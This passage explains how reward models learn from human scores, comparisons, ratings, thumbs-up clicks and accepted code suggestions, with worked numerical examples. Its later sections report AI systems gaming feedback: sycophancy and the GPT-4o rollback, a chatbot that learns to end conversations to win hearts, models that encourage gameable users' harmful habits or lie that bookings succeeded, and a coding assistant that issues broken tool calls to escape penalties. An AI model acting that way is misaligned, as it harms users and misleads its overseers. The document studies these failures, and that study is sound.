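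The window removes only changes in the overall level of the scores. If a trainer first prefers exploring a side passage to walking straight on, and later prefers the reverse, the two preferences still contradict each other. Short windows also prevent comparisons between a clumsy run in the first minute and a good run in the ninth, although the contrast would be informative. Because two clips may be only half a second apart, a trainer who reacts a little more slowly than the system assumes may praise the wrong one.

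In tests with the top 15 trainers, performance dropped noticeably when Ji and Chen removed either the window or the tie margin. The drop without the window is better evidence of drift than the look-alike clips are. If the errors in the scores were purely random, comparisons across the whole session should work at least as well as local ones.

### Forty-five pairs from ten scores

Ten scores give 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. A ten-minute session with a score every half second has 1,200 scores, and moving a ten-score window along one score at a time produces about 10,800 different pairs.

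These pairs add no information to the scores. If clip A scored higher than B, and B higher than C, comparing A with C adds nothing. A full ranking of ten clips carries at most log₂(10!), or about 22 bits, while 45 independent comparisons could carry 45 bits.

The errors aren't independent either. If the trainer accidentally gives the worst clip in a window the highest score, all nine of its comparisons are wrong. If she had made 45 separate comparisons, one mistake would have affected only one. The extra pairs may make the reward model easier to train, but an engineer who treated them as 45 separate judgements would be overconfident.

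### When comparisons beat raw scores

Ji and Chen started each method from agents saved when the trainer left. Training then continued for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze task, with a reward model replacing the trainer. They present the results as learning curves averaged over five runs, which show how the methods rank more clearly than the size of the gaps between them.

With the top 15 trainers, comparisons derived from one trainer's scores clearly outperformed the raw scores on all three tasks. With all 50, they did slightly worse than the raw scores in Find Treasure. Ji and Chen attribute this to noise and bias in the weaker trainers' feedback.

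Noise may hurt the comparisons so much because subtracting one score from another combines their random errors, which doubles the variance of the error, even though it cancels the leniency the scores share. Suppose two clips differ in quality by 0.3. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the better clip scores higher 86% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.6, this falls to 64%. Local comparisons therefore suit a trainer who scores carefully but whose standards drift. If the trainer is erratic, a model of the raw scores can at least use the large differences between early and late behaviour.

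### Pooling trainers by vote

A second version of Pref-GUIDE combines the trainers' feedback. It fits a separate reward model to each trainer's comparisons. All 50 models then vote on each pair of clips, including pairs that their own trainers never saw. A vote for clip A counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a vote for clip B as 0. If 35 models prefer A, 10 call a tie and 5 prefer B, the average is 40/50 = 0.8. The method then trains a final reward model on these averages.

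Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 0.8 asks for a score difference of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4. A simple majority rule would label the pair 1 and push the two scores ever further apart, even if the vote had been 26 to 24. In Ji and Chen's tests, averaged votes worked better than majority labels. They also beat a single reward model trained on everyone's data in the maze tasks. (The paper is inconsistent about Bowling, where it describes the single model as better but also says that averaged votes did best on all three tasks.)

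Voting beat both raw scores and single-trainer comparisons on every task, and it did about as well with all 50 trainers as with the top 15. In the maze tasks, it also beat a reward hand-written by experts and based on the area explored and the distance to the target. Zhang and colleagues had treated that reward as an upper bound for their method.

If each of the 50 models ranked a pair correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority would be right about 92% of the time. But as with the pooled corrections in the corridor, voting would not remove a mistake that most trainers shared.

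The vote also uses far more human time. In Find Treasure, it draws on 500 minutes of scoring, compared with 10 for a single trainer's reward model. Averaging 50 models of the raw scores as well would have helped separate the benefit of pooling from that of comparisons.

Ji and Chen also counted whose models cast the winning votes. The 15 trainers with the lowest test scores make up 30% of the group, and their models cast 29% to 30% of the winning votes on each task. The top 15 trainers' models cast 30% to 31%. The two groups' models therefore agreed with the consensus about equally often, which is surprising if the low scorers gave much noisier feedback. Some of the top 15's advantage under the other methods may come from the live phase, since their agents may already have been better when the trainers left.

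### Six kinds of feedback from a program

Ji and Chen's study derived its comparisons from scores, so nobody in it chose between two clips. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of inputs, all simulated by programs. Six of its ten environments have simulated bodies that run, walk, hop or swim, one is a robot-arm task, and three are driving tasks. Each dataset has 10,000 labelled clips of up to 50 steps, taken from policies at different stages of training.

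| Kind of feedback | What the program supplies | What the reward model learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | A number from 1 to 10, based on the clip's return | To predict the rating |
| Comparison | The clip with the higher return, leaving out near-ties | To prefer that clip |
| Correction | An expert policy's run from the same starting state, if it has a higher return | To prefer the expert's run to the original |
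| Demonstration | The same expert runs, without the originals | To prefer them to random behaviour |
| Description | The average reward in a cluster of similar states and actions | To predict that average |
| Descriptive preference | Which of two clusters has the higher average reward | To prefer that cluster |

The four kinds that involve a preference use the Bradley–Terry formula. For ratings, training minimises the squared error

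(v − Σ r̂(s, a))²

where v is the rating and the sum adds up the model's scores for the steps in the clip. A 50-step clip with a rating of 8 should therefore average 0.16 per step. Descriptions use the same loss on a single representative state and action.

Ten thousand labels of one kind aren't equivalent to ten thousand of another. A comparison gives at most one bit of information about up to 100 steps. A description gives almost the true reward for one small region of states and actions, so little credit assignment remains. But people probably couldn't supply descriptions, since nobody knows the average reward for a particular set of joint angles and motor forces. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that they would be difficult to collect.

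### Adding noise

Metz and colleagues simulate human error by adding random noise whose strength depends on a parameter β. They replace each rating with a draw from a normal distribution centred on the correct value, with a standard deviation of 10β and cut off at 1 and 10. For comparisons, they add noise to the clips' returns and flip the label if the order changes, so pairs with similar returns flip most often. Corrections and descriptive preferences can flip in the same way. They add noise to descriptions in proportion to the range of rewards across clusters, and to the recorded states and actions in demonstrations.

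The cut-offs make the rating errors partly systematic, because there is more room for error towards the middle of the scale. With β = 0.5, a correct rating of 8 becomes 6.1 on average, and a 3 becomes 4.9. Collecting more ratings would not restore the original gap of 5 points, although the better clip would still have the higher average.

The same β may also be a harder test for some kinds of feedback than for others. A reward model can probably still distinguish a distorted demonstration from random behaviour, but a little noise is enough to reverse a close comparison. Metz and colleagues also warn that their scheme may underestimate human error, because people sometimes press the wrong key or misunderstand the task, even on easy pairs.

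### What the simulated feedback taught

Without noise, some kinds of feedback produced policies as good as the experts in three environments. In others, such as the four-legged "ant" and the swimmer, the policies were much worse than those trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, but demonstrations did best for the swimmer. Comparisons are the standard choice, but other kinds of feedback matched or beat them in several environments.

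With fewer labels, every kind of feedback did worse, but comparisons held up relatively well, while ratings and descriptions declined noticeably. This test may have been unfair to ratings and descriptions, because the researchers set the rating bands and clusters using the full dataset and didn't recompute them for the smaller sample.

The policies were often surprisingly robust to noise, especially those trained on descriptions. Moderate noise sometimes improved performance, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise stopped the reward model from learning too much from pairs that were nearly equal. But they averaged only three runs for each noise level, so some of the improvements could be due to chance.

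### Agreement with the true reward

Metz and colleagues also measured how closely each learned reward correlated with the true one on separate data. In the simulated-body tasks, the correlation was high for every kind of feedback except corrections and demonstrations. As noise increased, the correlation fell most for ratings and comparisons. It was more stable for descriptions, and for demonstrations it started low but changed less.

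However, this agreement poorly predicted how well the final policy performed. The ant's learned rewards correlated strongly with the true reward, yet its policies did badly. The correlations were lower for the simulated humanoid, but some of its policies, particularly those trained with rewards learned from demonstrations, were nearly as good as the experts.

The corridor shows how this can happen. Suppose the true reward is 1 for every step right and −1 for every step left, with a discount factor of 0.9. The earlier learned reward, which gives 1 for the step into cell 10 and 0 for everything else, has a correlation of only 0.24 with the true reward across the 18 combinations of cell and action, but it leads to the same best policy. Another learned reward is correct for 17 of the 18 combinations but gives 1 instead of −1 for bumping against the wall in cell 1. Its correlation with the true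 reward is 0.89, but a learner that starts in cell 1 never leaves, because staying there is worth 10 and walking to the goal is worth 6.1.

Correlation weights all errors of the same size equally, so it may not reveal the one that leads to over-optimisation. To find out whether a reward model is good enough, an engineer therefore has to train a policy on it and look at what the policy does.

### How real raters differ from the simulation

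The program bases its ratings and comparisons on the return, but people also notice other things. Cao and colleagues asked five volunteers to compare clips of simulated robots, with each clip's return displayed above it. In some pairs, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return, because behaviour that earns a high return can still look clumsy or indirect.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) tested a rating-based method with eight people. It reports that they often gave different ratings to runs with similar returns, which a simulated teacher would not do. Even so, on a simulated arm and a one-legged hopper, their ratings produced policies only slightly worse than those from simulated ratings.

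### Combining the kinds, and what a single route leaves out

Using several kinds of feedback together might help if they have different weaknesses. Metz and colleagues rescaled the six reward models' predictions and averaged them. For the simulated "cheetah", this matched the best single kind of feedback, but for the two-legged walker it did no better than the six kinds did on average. In preliminary tests on the cheetah, every pair of kinds that left out corrections did better than either kind alone.

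*MAVRL* (2026) argues that converting all feedback into one form, such as comparisons, can hide information specific to each kind. Its method infers one underlying reward from all the feedback, using a separate model of how each kind depends on that reward.

In both approaches, feedback still reaches the policy only through a reward model. Metz and colleagues' main experiments therefore compare the information in six kinds of feedback, not different ways of using feedback to train a policy. Their corrections indicate only that the expert's whole run was better than the learner's, whereas DAgger would train the policy to copy the expert's action in each state. The weak results for corrections in the preliminary tests are therefore not evidence against DAgger.

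The study includes one baseline without a reward model, a policy cloned from demonstrations containing about 500,000 state-action pairs. Many of the demonstrations began in states that weaker policies had reached, so they may contain more examples of recovery than ordinary expert recordings. But the cloned policy was a small network, with two layers of 32 units, and learned only from the recordings. The policies trained on learned rewards could practise in the simulator, for a million steps or more in the simulated-body tasks. A difference in scores could therefore come from network size or amount of practice as well as from the route, and Metz and colleagues draw no conclusion about routes from this baseline.

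## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in chat models

The trainers in GUIDE scored an agent every half second because researchers had asked them to. A chat user sees one answer and can click thumbs-up, thumbs-down or neither. Developers are tempted to train on these clicks because they are free and come from the people who use the product.

### One answer, few raters

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can reflect the prompt's effect on the user's mood, which cancels in a comparison because both answers respond to the same prompt. A user who learns that she owes more tax may click thumbs-down on a correct answer, while one who says goodbye may approve almost any reply. A user rating a single answer also has no alternative to judge it against.

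Most users don't rate responses. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 65 clicks on "dislike" in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that users of a public AI reviewing tool voted on 2.5% of the 27,587 comments it showed them, with 1.44 positive votes for each negative one. Other clicks can be hard to interpret. Users of that tool marked as "resolved" 41% of the comments they had voted down and 24% of those they had voted up, apparently because the button also got rid of comments they disagreed with.

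People who rate answers tend to be very pleased or very annoyed. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), a plain average of their ratings can be 40 to 50 percentage points away from the true quality. Suppose 80% of a model's answers satisfy the user, and people rate 1% of the satisfying answers and 5% of the others. Only 44% of the ratings will be positive, however many the developer collects. If a friendlier tone makes satisfied users twice as likely to rate, the figure rises to 62%, even though no more users are satisfied. Correcting this bias requires some knowledge of who rates. In the paper's simulations, statistical corrections based on few assumptions about who rates still missed the true average by 22 to 33 points.

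### KTO: learning directly from good and bad labels

DPO needs pairs of answers, so it can't use a lone thumbs-up. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the rejected answer with a reference point. The idea comes from prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to some expectation.

As in DPO, the method measures how far an answer's probability has moved from the starting model's:

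r(x, y) = log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

The loss for each labelled answer is

good answer: λ₊ [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

bad answer: λ₋ [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

The weights λ₊ and λ₋ set how much each kind of label counts. The reference point z is the KL divergence of the policy from the starting model, which is the average of r over the policy's own answers. A good answer therefore has to gain more than the policy's answers do on average. If training raises its probability only by moving the whole policy away from the starting model, z rises too and the loss doesn't improve. Computing z exactly would take too long, so the researchers estimate it by pairing each prompt with an answer to a different prompt and averaging the results.

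With β = 0.1 and both weights at 1, every answer starts with a loss of 0.5. For an answer labelled "good", the loss falls to 0.12 when r is 20 above z. The loss also flattens when r is far below z. If r is 50 below z, a "good" label pushes on the policy less than 3% as hard as it did at the start. In DPO, a pair that the policy ranks wrongly by the same margin pushes almost twice as hard as at the start. A label that strongly contradicts the policy therefore has little effect in KTO. This helps if the label is a mistake, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the policy may also fail to learn from correct labels on difficult cases.

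The KTO paper tested the method mainly by splitting existing comparisons into one good and one bad label, and KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. One experiment kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The resulting policy beat the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO on the full data, though each figure has a margin of error of almost 4 points. KTO also did better than DPO when 90% of the good answers were discarded and the rest were given about 13 times the weight. This result is useful because real ratings are rarely half good and half bad.

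But every answer in these datasets had a label, so the tests show that KTO can work without pairs, but not how well it works when users choose what to rate. When raters disagree about an answer, KTO with equal weights moves towards the majority view, so it will make the model more flattering if most raters enjoy flattery. DPO may not follow the majority. If 60% prefer answer A and β is 0.1, the best DPO policy still favours B when the starting model made B more than 58 times as likely as A. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider following the majority an advantage of KTO, but note that the raters may not represent the public and that majority rule conflicts with many theories of fairness.

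### A reward model trained on hearts

KTO learns only from rated answers. A reward model can also score unrated ones, which matters when users rate very few messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a reward model at Meta from the heart reactions that users of its chatbot give to about 0.1% of messages. They trained a classifier on a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, to predict whether a message would get one. The classifier treated messages without a heart as negative examples, whereas TAMER does not treat missing feedback as negative.

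They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and gave real users versions with different weights on hearts. They had trained the helpfulness reward model on annotators' comparisons.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
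| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The model also learned to end conversations. Users often send a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely to get one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the one that gave hearts more weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

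This is over-optimisation of a reward model that was very good by the usual test. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained for hearts, the classifier's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down proper refusals. Han and colleagues relied on the other two reward models to compensate.

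### Ratings that favour agreement

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a model to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In a live experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. The sycophantic version made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they also trusted it more.

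If ratings reflect that kind of satisfaction, their errors are all in the same direction, so collecting more ratings makes the wrong result more certain. Suppose 60% of raters give an honest answer a thumbs-up and 70% give one to a flattering answer. With 50 ratings of each, the honest answer still has about a 12% chance of scoring higher. With 1,000 of each, the chance falls to about one in a million.

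### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about a day.

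OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, says that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

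A small change in weighting can change which answer training favours. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer has the higher total if thumbs make up less than a third of the weight, and the flattering one does if they make up more. These numbers are invented because OpenAI didn't publish its weights. It also didn't report an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the accounts don't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal.

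Several checks before the release failed to stop it. The results of automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", though none explicitly reported sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI gave this more weight than the testers' doubts. Such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among their measures, so a bias in those clicks could raise both a model's reward in training and its score in the trial.

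OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with personality, deception or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when trial results look good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early-testing phase, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction.

Sycophancy may also come from sources other than ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether models are sycophantic before preference training. One group found that they were, but a later test on OpenAI's models did not reproduce the result. Training for tone alone can also increase errors. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models trained to sound warmer gave wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often, and 11 points more often when the user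 had stated a belief.

### Simulated users who reward harm

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model is repeatedly trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models gave the ratings, and the researchers used KTO to train the model on the results.

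In the four settings, simulated users sought support for a harmful habit, asked for help with a booking that was going to fail, wanted advice on whether to try something risky, or asked political questions. The users in each setting tended to reward bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use, reporting failed bookings as successful, leaving out the risks of dangerous choices and agreeing with extreme political views.

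Realistically, not everyone would reward such answers, so in the first setting the researchers made only some users "gameable", with descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice.

A model that can identify gameable users can learn to harm them even if they make up only 2% of users. Suppose a harmful answer gets a reward of +1 from a gameable user and −1 from anyone else. If the model treated all users alike, its harmful answers would average −0.96, and it would soon stop giving them. If it can tell users apart, it can get +1 by giving harmful answers only to the 2% and avoid the −1 from everyone else. Paid annotators are harder to exploit this way because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

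Williams and colleagues then tried some safeguards:

- They mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.
- They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failures and learned to talk users out of booking instead.
- They ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Scores often barely changed, and with 2% of users gameable they matched those of the original model. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the model much safer.

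The harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. These models are now old, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm. The experiment shows that models can learn through training to find and exploit such users, but it can't show how many real users rate this way.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations on Claude.ai for signs that the model might distort someone's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over their personal decisions. Distorted beliefs were the most common type, with severe cases in 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations sampled. Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three received more thumbs-up than average.

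However, conversations received fewer thumbs-up than average when they showed that a judgement or action had already gone against the user's own values. In some, people had sent messages that the model wrote for them and immediately regretted it. Ratings given before the consequences are known can therefore be the opposite of those given afterwards, which supports OpenAI's plan to consider long-term satisfaction. But users who acted on false beliefs mostly went on believing them, so waiting longer for their ratings might not help. The link between risk and approval is also only a correlation. People who already trust the model may both defer to it more and rate it more generously.

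Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes preferred the riskier answer too, so combining such a model with thumbs feedback would not reliably remove the bias.

### Follow-up messages and accepted code

Developers can also learn from what users do next. In the 40,000 sessions with 65 dislikes, Hong and colleagues found 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones, which they treat as signs of dissatisfaction. They also tested how well 26 language models could predict whether users had been satisfied with an answer. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified 89% of the answers that users had liked but only 62% of those they had disliked. A reward model trained on real feedback correctly identified 82% of the liked answers and 72% of the disliked ones.

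Follow-up messages have their own bias, because people complain when something breaks and otherwise get on with their work. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined about 36,000 turns with an in-house coding assistant and found strongly negative messages in about 0.2% of them and strongly positive ones in 0.03%. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) calls such feedback "noisy as a learning signal" in its title.

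Code completion gives a cleaner signal, because the user accepts or rejects every suggestion she sees. In September 2025, Cursor released a version of its autocomplete model, Tab, that it had trained on these decisions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance then has an expected reward of

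0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15

and one with a 10% chance has −0.15. The break-even point is 25%, so the model learns to stay silent below it.

Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update, so each update uses users' decisions about the current model's suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

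Every suggestion on the screen gets a label, so the labels don't come only from users who choose to rate. But the model still influences which of its outputs get a label. Cursor had this problem with Composer, the coding assistant that also learned to avoid bad grades by asking questions. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing *tool calls*, and the engineers originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues report that the assistant learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it was then not penalized for failing. The engineers fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the training data as negative examples.
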